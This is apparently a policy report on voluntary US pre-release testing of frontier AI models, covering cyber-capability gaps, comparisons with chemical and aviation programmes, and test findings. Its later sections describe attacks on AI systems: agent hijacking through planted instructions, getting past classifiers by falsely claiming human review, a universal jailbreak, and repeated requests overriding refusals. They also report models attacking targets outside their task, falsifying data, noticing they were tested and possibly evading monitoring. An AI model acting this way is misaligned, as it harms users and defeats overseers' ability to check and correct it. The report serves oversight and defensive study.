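Participation is voluntary in law, but on balance it was only partly voluntary for Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Better evidence would come from a leading developer declining a request and launching anyway, which neither company did. If the government allowed such a launch, the critics' case would be much weaker.

The two views also serve different aims. Pressure mainly serves detection, because it brings in developers who would rather not know what testing would find, and it can change a release, as it did with GPT-5.6. It has a mixed record of giving defenders time. About 20 partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before the public did, but the export controls took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it for defence, and none got it back for two weeks. The critics want published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. These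 would mainly serve outsiders' trust, since they would let people judge whether the government had acted on evidence or on a grudge.

Meeting those demands would also make the pressure more effective. A developer that knows what the government wants, and can trust it to leave the company alone once it complies, has a larger r and so a stronger reason to take part. Rasser proposes graded responses for this purpose. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring, a moderate risk of misuse would call for narrower access, and only an acute threat would call for an emergency order. Under this scale, Fable 5 might have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new classifier, and a company like Birch could roughly predict the consequences of an unwelcome finding.

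## Which developers and models the tests miss

The five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI make the most capable American models. The gaps in testing are among open-weight models, Chinese developers, smaller American companies and models that a developer uses in-house before releasing them.

### Who has signed, attended or promised

Having a testing agreement, attending the White House briefing of 4 August and promising to submit models are three different things. The table shows where the larger American developers stood in late 2026, based on public statements and press reports.

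| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | August briefing | Public word on submitting models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Since 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 | Reported present | Took part with GPT-5.6; no general promise reported |
| Anthropic | Since 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 | Reported present | Promised wider access before broad release for models that significantly advance security-related capabilities |
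| Google | Since May 2026 | Reported present | Gave access to 3.5 Flash Cyber; no general promise reported |
| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | Reported present | None reported |
| xAI | Since May 2026 | Not named in the main accounts | None reported |
| Meta | None reported | Reported present | Hoped in June to sign an agreement "soon" |
| Nvidia | None reported | Reported present | None reported |

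A developer that signs a testing agreement may still be free to withhold a model from testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements as enabling evaluation before release, but mentions no requirement that companies submit every model.

Meta is the most important developer the tests miss. In June the administration was pressing it by email to join, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, which relayed a New York Times report that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement. No report that Meta has signed one seems to have appeared since. Meta does test its own models, and its long safety report on Muse Spark, the model it launched in April, has sections on cybersecurity and loss of control. But Meta ran those tests on a model it wanted to release.

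There is less evidence about the briefing. *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the company was invited, anonymous sources said OpenAI and Anthropic were too, and Google declined to comment. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. None of the companies present seems to have since announced submitting a particular model under the framework. The government received GPT-5.6 and 3.5 Flash Cyber before the framework existed.

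The six signatories of the September accord, which doesn't involve government testing, differ from the developers with testing agreements. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no known testing agreement, and Microsoft has a testing agreement but didn't sign the accord.

### Open-weight models

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Testing before release matters most for these models because their developers can't withdraw them afterwards. Their safeguards are also easy to get past. When UK AISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, testers got past its occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times.

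A voluntary scheme could easily include American open-weight developers. The order doesn't exclude them, and a willing company could hand over its weights a month before publishing them. They may not be left out for long. Officials discussed open models at the August meetings, and Nvidia staff took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model or what submitting one would mean.

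A compulsory American scheme could cover the same companies whether or not they agreed to take part. Neither a voluntary nor a compulsory scheme would cover the strongest open-weight models that the two governments have tested, because Chinese companies make them.

In a July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI measured how far leading open-weight models trail closed ones, which customers can reach only through the developer's servers. The testers gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, at four levels of difficulty from novice to expert, with five attempts per task. They then found the closed model with the most similar results and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were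 released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The testers also ran the models on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. These two results for GLM-5.2 give the institute's headline range of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the main network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of cyber capability even at release. The range therefore describes the best open-weight model better than the typical one.

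AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for general capability, based on outside data.

### What a 30-day head start is worth

During the gap, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The gap lasts four to seven months, or about 122 to 213 days, so a 30-day head start covers 14 to 25 per cent of it. The last column uses the 13 days for which OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 before the public did.

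| Time until an open-weight model catches up | 30 days as a share | 13 days as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months (short end, 2026) | 25% | 11% |
| 7 months (long end, 2026) | 14% | 6% |
| 6 months (short end, 2025) | 16% | 7% |
| 10 months (long end, 2025) | 10% | 4% |

The 30-day column assumes that defenders have the model for those 30 days, but under the order the government has it then, before trusted partners do. Federal agencies might use the time to patch their own systems, but a hospital's head start begins only with the release to trusted partners. The 13-day column is the only one based on an actual release.

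The shares also assume that the open-weight model's release date does not depend on the closed model's. If the open-weight developer learns from the closed model's public answers, holding back the closed model for 30 days also delays the open-weight model. Defenders would then gain 30 days, which would be 12 to 20 per cent of a longer period.

A third assumption is that the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly. A higher percentage also isn't good news in itself. The same 30 days is a larger share of defenders' time in 2026 than in 2025 because they have less time overall.

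Finally, the calculation treats every day as equally useful. A bank that needs six weeks to install a patch gets little from 13 days, while a software company that can release a patch overnight might fix its most serious vulnerabilities in that time.

### Chinese developers

A voluntary American scheme would almost certainly not attract Chinese developers. Moonshot AI or DeepSeek would have to give an unreleased model to a government whose signals-intelligence agency decides what counts as dangerous, and would get little in return. A compulsory scheme could regulate what such companies sell in the United States, and perhaps which models American cloud companies may host. But it could not make a company in Beijing submit a model before publishing it, or stop an attacker from downloading the weights elsewhere.

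The remaining option is to test models after release, which doesn't require the developer's consent. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month it came out, on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics. It judged the model the most capable from China so far, but still behind the leading American models. CAISI later found GLM-5.2's overall cyber capability to be on par with that of Opus 4.6, as the British testers did on their short tasks.

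In the summer of 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two tests:

- *ExploitBench*, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it completes between reaching the faulty code and running any code it likes on the target.
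- *The Last Ones* is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, flaws taken to full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

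Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed model completed it in six or seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. As TechInformed points out, the test network had no defenders and the testers did not penalize commands that would set off alarms, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on well-guarded companies.

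The comparison also understates how useful Kimi K3 is to an attacker. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A criminal may well choose a weaker model that helps over a stronger one that blocks the request.

Private evaluators can test frontier models too. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but Kimi K3 produced no verified solution to any task in the firm's hardest set.

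Tests like these can show a small company roughly what an attacker can now do, but they can't undo the release of the weights. They also help the public only if someone publishes the results. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing them. The developer of an unreleased American model may still change something in response to an unpublished test, but once a model is on thousands of computers, such a test helps only the officials who read it and whoever they choose to tell.

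### Smaller American developers

Many smaller American companies haven't seen the framework, and Semafor wrote that companies that officials didn't brief could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. They can't weigh the confidentiality terms without reading them. This gap would be the easiest to close, since the government could publish the framework, or at least send it to any developer that asked. Under a compulsory scheme, the government would have to give these companies the rules in some form, because it could hardly punish them for breaking rules they hadn't seen. Testers can also examine a small company's model after release, and if the model is closed, the company can still fix or withdraw it.

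Some smaller and open-source labs also told Nolan they worry that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Open-weight developers would be hurt most, because they may have no way to get such approval. The effect is limited because the government doesn't say which models it has tested. But a developer can advertise a good result, as Anthropic did when it relaunched Fable 5, and a hospital comparing two products may not ask why only one mentions a government review.

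The exclusion could also help open models. Nolan notes that companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles. In August, five Democratic senators warned Trump that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models could make Chinese ones look more predictable to deploy, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026). Chinese models are already far cheaper. At advertised prices, UK AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on the short cyber tasks that both models solved every time.

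There isn't enough evidence yet to say which effect is larger. A bank with strict compliance rules may prefer the reviewed model, while a start-up watching its costs probably won't care whether a model was reviewed. Letting open-weight developers volunteer on the same terms would remove much of the unfairness, though it wouldn't make their models easier to regulate after release.

### Models in use before release

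A new model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, as when agents running partly on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A model that the developer never releases may fall outside the scheme altogether, because the order's timetable is based on a planned release date.

The optional scheme could reach these models in principle. By May 2026 CAISI had evaluated some leading models that were still unreleased. But officials reportedly want versions as close to launch as possible, so the review comes near the end of internal use. If a company starts using a model internally in January, submits it in May and launches it in June, its engineers have worked with it for four months before an official sees it. Even if the framework restricts the developer's own staff during the review, as Nolan suspects, that would cover at most the last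 30 days.

A compulsory scheme would have the same gap if it applied only to models being released. To close it, the law would have to require testing earlier, such as at the end of training or when the company's own staff first use the model.

The September accord deals with this risk more directly than the framework does. Reuters reported that at the meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would monitor their models, partly to ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies will apply these controls themselves and hire the auditors who check them.

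### Is it enough to test the leaders?

The case for testing only the leading models is that they reach dangerous capabilities first. The most capable models in UK AISI's cyber tests have always been closed, and CAISI's comparisons show Chinese models behind American ones at every point since early 2025. If testers find that a leading model can break into a power company, everyone else has some months' warning before an open-weight model can do the same. Testing less capable models too would cost more and reveal little that testers didn't already know.

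Safeguards on the leading models may also slow the others down. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits, because Anthropic's filters block most answers about advanced attacks, so any copied training data would lack them. If so, a government test that leads Anthropic to strengthen its filters also affects a Chinese model that no American official can test before release. This is speculative, since the accusation is unproven and Kimi K3 may be weak at exploits for other reasons.

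The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one capable model. If five developers delay a launch or add safeguards and a sixth publishes equally capable weights, attackers will use the sixth developer's model. By UK AISI's estimate, such weights will be published within months even if every American company cooperates.

Each argument is right about a different aim. Testing the leading developers is mostly enough to detect dangerous capabilities and give defenders time, provided that no developer outside the scheme overtakes them. Meta has the resources to do so, and a sudden advance there could come without any warning from the testers. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from attackers, testing the leaders can only delay their access, and a single developer outside the scheme can end that delay.

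The reported definition of a covered model makes the problem worse. If only "state-of-the-art" models qualify, a model that matches the leader of six months ago isn't covered, even though it can do everything that worried officials about that leader. A fixed capability threshold would at least cover trailing American developers once their models reached it.

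## How well voluntary programmes have worked

A developer that agrees to testing may break its promise, or may do only what it would have done anyway. Checking whether a company kept its promise requires a record of what it did. Checking whether the promise changed anything also requires a comparison with companies that made no promise. That comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If mostly careful companies join a scheme, members will look better than outsiders even when the scheme does nothing. If careless companies join to deflect criticism, members may look worse even when the scheme helps.

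### The AI companies' record since 2023

The most thorough check of AI companies covers the commitments they made to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on them. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

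The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Sharing information with government, the promise closest to pre-deployment testing, had one of the lowest scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, for their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Google and Microsoft had signed similar agreements by May 2026, which would raise the total to four companies.

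The companies also did badly on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits the companies' scores. Five companies scored above zero and none earned more than two of the three points, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well without describing how could still get one. Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for watermarking them. The two scorers also agreed on only 76% of their initial decisions, when two people guessing at random would agree on about half.

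The companies' own account of their record is somewhat more favourable. Wang and colleagues report that six of the seven original signatories told MIT Technology Review in 2024 how they had carried out their commitments. They cited safety research, watermarking and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but had less to show for information sharing and public reporting.

The study doesn't account for self-selection, because it has no comparison group and no scores from before the commitments. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. The commitments may have worked better on the first group, or the companies that already took safety more seriously may have signed first. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

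### Early access in Britain

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced an agreement with AI companies to test new models before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. The detailed terms never became public.

Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given UK AISI their models to test before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had just launched Claude 3 without allowing time for such tests. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

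Other evidence makes the record less clear. AISI wrote in its *Fourth progress report* that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. People at the institute and at one company reportedly said in private that DeepMind was not the only developer sharing unreleased models. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee said in May it was "concerned" by suggestions that access was missing, but added "if true". The institute evidently had some early access, but without the terms of the agreement, nobody outside could show that a company had broken it.

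Access later improved without a law. Google DeepMind gave the institute Gemini 3 before release in 2025. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But outsiders cannot work out what share of new models the institute receives. When a parliamentarian asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given similar access, the minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

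### The complaint over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. In 2023 Google had promised the White House a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly such a release, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

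Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind on 29 August of violating its safety commitments. The campaign group PauseAI, which organised the protest, counts 63 parliamentarians on the page for its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). PauseAI says Google published its first safety report almost a month after release. In late April, Google added a mention of outside testers but didn't name them or say whether any government was involved.

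Google said it was keeping its commitments. It had labelled the March version experimental, so it is debatable whether this was a full release. Google eventually published a report, but it told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it, so the institute's tests came too late to affect the launch. The complaint may have contributed to the institute's early access to Gemini 3, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

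### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also withdraw a promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

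Anthropic gave two reasons, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It wanted more flexible responses than a fixed trigger allowed, and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The second reason is somewhat persuasive, since a company that stops alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. But Anthropic was always going to lose ground to its competitors by pausing, and the pledge had value because the company said it would pause anyway.

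Anthropic made the change openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them, so the company replaced a promise about its actions partly with promises about disclosure. A study of compliance could easily miss this change, because a company can't break a promise it has withdrawn. By July 2026 Anthropic listed nine versions of the policy in less than three years. A developer could change its mind about government testing just as quickly.

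### What happened at the chemical plants

None of these cases shows what the AI companies would have done without their promises. Research on American chemical plants comes closer to showing the effect of a voluntary scheme, because it can compare members with non-members. Since 1987 the law has required larger plants in both groups to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

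The chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The programme required every member of the association to adopt more than 100 management practices, and let each company set its own targets and assess its own progress. The association could expel a company for persistently ignoring the rules, but had never done so when King and Lenox published their evaluation, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000.

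They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility's relative emissions were its actual emissions minus this estimate, on a standardised scale. Their basic model was

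improvement = βx + δM + error

where M is 1 for a member of Responsible Care and 0 for other companies, and x stands for the company's size, visibility, starting emissions and other characteristics. If the programme worked, δ should be positive.

In the basic model, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than comparable non-members. Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership shielded these companies, because outsiders could no longer easily tell them apart from the good performers.

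The controls in x correct for self-selection only to the extent that the researchers could measure the differences between companies. They also ran a version that gave each company its own baseline, which removes any lasting difference between members and non-members. The negative effect was then no longer statistically significant. This version is a weak test, because δ is estimated only from companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The safest reading is that there is no sign of a benefit and the evidence of harm is uncertain.

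The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members of Responsible Care improved faster than before, while members improved at the same pace as before. The programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it, an effect that comparing members with non-members would miss. The industry replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

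In 1991 the EPA began a voluntary programme called 33/50, which asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. The EPA offered publicity and certificates, and companies could refuse or drop out without penalty. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% target a year early, but reductions made after 1988 and before the programme began also counted towards the target.

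Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, tried to separate the programme's effect from the effect of companies' wish for good publicity. Among 2,034 facilities owned by 197 participating companies, they compared those that made their own commitment with those that didn't. Publicity gave a facility little reason to commit separately, since it could benefit from its parent company's reputation anyway. Dirtier facilities committed more often, but the researchers found no link between committing and lower releases of the 17 chemicals.

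If a parent company cut emissions at all its plants because it had joined 33/50, this comparison would show no effect even though the programme worked. Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna, who also included facilities of companies that never joined, found in 2009 that taking part was associated with a significant fall in emissions. An evaluation of a voluntary programme in Ohio found that air emissions fell among the companies the state had invited, whether or not they joined, so being invited by a regulator may matter more than joining.

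### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Voluntary reporting in American aviation has a better record. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had been unsure how low their clearance allowed them to fly, and a United Airlines crew had faced a similar problem in October. The next year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited people to report such hazards. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*. The pilots' union told the FAA that an agency that punishes pilots couldn't also be the one to receive the reports.

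The space agency NASA took over receiving the reports in April 1976. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In one recent case, an alert led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather.

The FAA gives pilots a strong reason to report by not fining them or suspending their licence for a violation they report within ten days, provided that it was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was their first in five years. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it puts a report in its public database. About 42% of reports don't involve a broken rule, so immunity isn't the only motive for reporting.

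These figures show that people use the system, not that it prevents accidents. There is no comparison group to correct for self-selection, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based only on the number of reports. But self-selection matters less when the aim is to find hazards. A report of a confusing runway marking is useful even if the pilot who sent it is not typical, and if one pilot doesn't report the marking, another may. By contrast, only the developer can submit an unreleased AI model for testing.

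### How far the comparison holds

There were about 1,500 American chemical companies, but only five AI developers have testing agreements with CAISI. With so few developers, no statistical method could separate the effect of the scheme from differences between the companies. If one of the five left, participation would fall by a fifth.

Having few companies can also make cooperation easier, as the American nuclear power industry shows. Its operators set up their own safety institute, which political scientist Joseph Rees considers highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care. Nuclear power had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator with the power to punish backed the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a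 shutdown. AI developers are similarly few, but they compete much harder.

The pace of AI development is another problem. King and Lenox had six years of data from after Responsible Care began. In six years, AI developers will have replaced their current models many times, and different companies may be at the frontier.

Harms from AI are also harder to see than pollution, which can be measured each year. A company that cuts its pollution by a third has clearly done some good, but victims of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model was involved. A model's dangerous abilities could also go unused for months and then do enormous damage once, so a quiet first year under EO 14409 would be weak evidence that the scheme works.

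### Four conditions for success

Despite these differences, voluntary schemes tend to do well under similar conditions. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King names pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, together with clear and impartial checks on compliance. Russell Mills, who studied the FAA's disclosure programmes, likewise says in Federal News Network's *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA* that companies have no incentive to disclose violations without the prospect of a fine. The table checks three of the older programmes and the American AI scheme against four conditions.

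| | Responsible Care, to 1996 | 33/50 | Aviation reporting | American AI scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public measures | Yes, from federal emissions data | Yes, from the same data | Partly: reports without names, but no measure of accidents prevented | No |
| Outside verification | No, companies assessed themselves | No audit, but the law required emissions reports | NASA's analysts screen every report | Government tests the models it receives |
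| Penalty for leaving | Expulsion, never used | None | Pilots who don't report lose the protection | None in the order |
| Threat of law | None tied to the programme | None tied to the programme | Fines and licence suspensions | Export controls, used in June 2026 |
| Result | Members improved no faster | Disputed | Over two million reports, effect on accidents unproven | Too early to tell |

The American scheme does worst on public measures of performance. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seemed well designed, and researchers could discover its weak results only because the law made companies publish their emissions. If voluntary AI testing were failing in the same way, nobody outside government could do an equivalent study, because even the list of participants is secret.

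Government testing of frontier AI does better on verification than the chemical industry's programme, because officials examine the model itself, whereas the chemical companies graded their own progress. But officials test only the models that developers submit, and outsiders can't yet judge how good the tests are. The external auditors under the September 2026 accord won't check the government's tests.

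A developer that left the American scheme might not even get bad publicity, the mildest penalty, because outsiders wouldn't know it had left.

The threat of law is strong but unpredictable, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. The FAA's offer is predictable, because pilots can read the conditions beforehand and know what will happen if they report. Reporting sharply reduces the chance of punishment, so r in the earlier inequality is large.

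The FAA's failed attempt in 1975 suggests a further condition, that the body receiving the information should not be the one that imposes penalties. The Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the bureau that handles export controls, so a developer that gives CAISI a model may be supplying evidence for a ban. Moving the tests to another agency would remove only part of this risk. NASA can protect pilots by deleting their names, but there are so few frontier models that officials could usually tell from the results which company built the model.

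## What government tests have found and what developers changed

Government testers have found weaknesses in frontier models, and developers have fixed several of them, one within a day. But nobody has publicly documented a developer postponing a launch because of a specific flaw that a government tester found. Much of this evidence comes from the developers, and it covers only a few of the models that the American and British institutes have tested.

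### How testers examine an unreleased model

Test results depend heavily on which version of the model the testers get. Testers who use the ordinary product can't easily tell whether a model can't answer a question or is refusing to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, includes an example from a biology test. Astra correctly answered 63% of 60 questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two, so it could be above or below the warning level.

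Developers can reduce this problem by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, or by switching off the filters around the model. But testers checking whether the safeguards work need the version customers will get.

Fixed sets of tasks take few resources to run, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of beforehand. Experts can test for more than that. OpenAI's own specialists asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, under rules that barred them from giving it any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but only on a copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Experts also test safeguards by trying to get past them. Four private firms did this with Astra before launch, and OpenAI showed them which layer had blocked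 each attempt, information that ordinary users don't get.

UK AISI tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* also describes plans to test other autonomous behaviour, such as whether a model can create copies of itself online.

Because a model may behave differently each time, testers repeat the same task. If a model does something in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

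1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

UK AISI saw Astra attack targets outside its task in 60 of 499 simulated runs under one set of instructions and in 2 of 500 under a stricter set. The table shows the formula's results for those two rates.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% (60 of 499) | 72% | 24 |
| 0.4% (2 of 500) | 4% | 748 |

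Ten runs would usually have caught the common behaviour but almost always missed the rare one, which a developer with millions of users would still see often.

Finally, testers run older models on the same tasks, since a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Digital Today reported that on UK AISI's hardest short cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Mythos model 68.6%. The institute learned from this that a second company had reached roughly the level that had caused alarm a few weeks earlier. A fair comparison requires similar access to both models. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, measured how often Astra's reasoning included remarks that it was being tested. It had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 on this measure because it couldn't read the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

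### What fits into 30 days

EO 14409 allows 30 days, which is enough for a lot of automated testing. Apollo had Astra for three days, with fast access for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also completed 20,000 control runs. Long attacks take more time. Astra took 41 hours to break the browser, but a single machine could still run 17 searches of that length, one after another, in 30 days.

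Skilled testers are harder to find than computing time. They have to adapt their tools to the model, read the records of strange runs and design new tests when they find something unexpected. UK AISI couldn't finish its tests of how well Astra might evade monitoring while working as an agent, and it warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Apollo thought its short testing window was one reason not to treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model.

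Fixes also take time. Anthropic needed at most 18 days to train the new classifier for Fable 5 in June. If testers reported a similar weakness on day 21 of a 30-day review, the developer would have nine days to fix it, and the testers would have no time to check the fix. Some questions take much longer than a month to answer. OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology partly as a precaution, and says that laboratory studies with human participants might change that judgement.

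### Flaws that developers fixed in 2025

The clearest successes came in 2025, when CAISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI and Anthropic products under voluntary agreements. AISI published an account of the collaboration that September, at about the same time as the two companies published theirs.

One of the products was ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped its staff understand the system, and then attacked the released product. OpenAI said CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the agent follows. CAISI could then control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they were logged in to. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

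UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It had unusually deep access, including versions of the models without some of their guardrails and the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. It sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software or policies and to others by retraining its classifiers.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the classifiers that guard its models. The testers found they could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not detect them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards because a patch for that one attack would not have stopped similar attacks.

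Neither company reported delaying a release. All these flaws were in the software and filters around the model. Developers can change those without retraining the model, which probably explains why the companies fixed the flaws so quickly. The companies also chose what to tell the public, and reporting a flaw they had decided not to fix would have made the collaboration look bad.

### A capability is harder to fix

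In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 soon became the second. In a later round, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

The move from no complete attacks to three was important because it showed that a model could now complete an attack alone on a network of this kind. The later rise from three to six is weaker evidence of improvement. If the true success rate had been the same in both rounds, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

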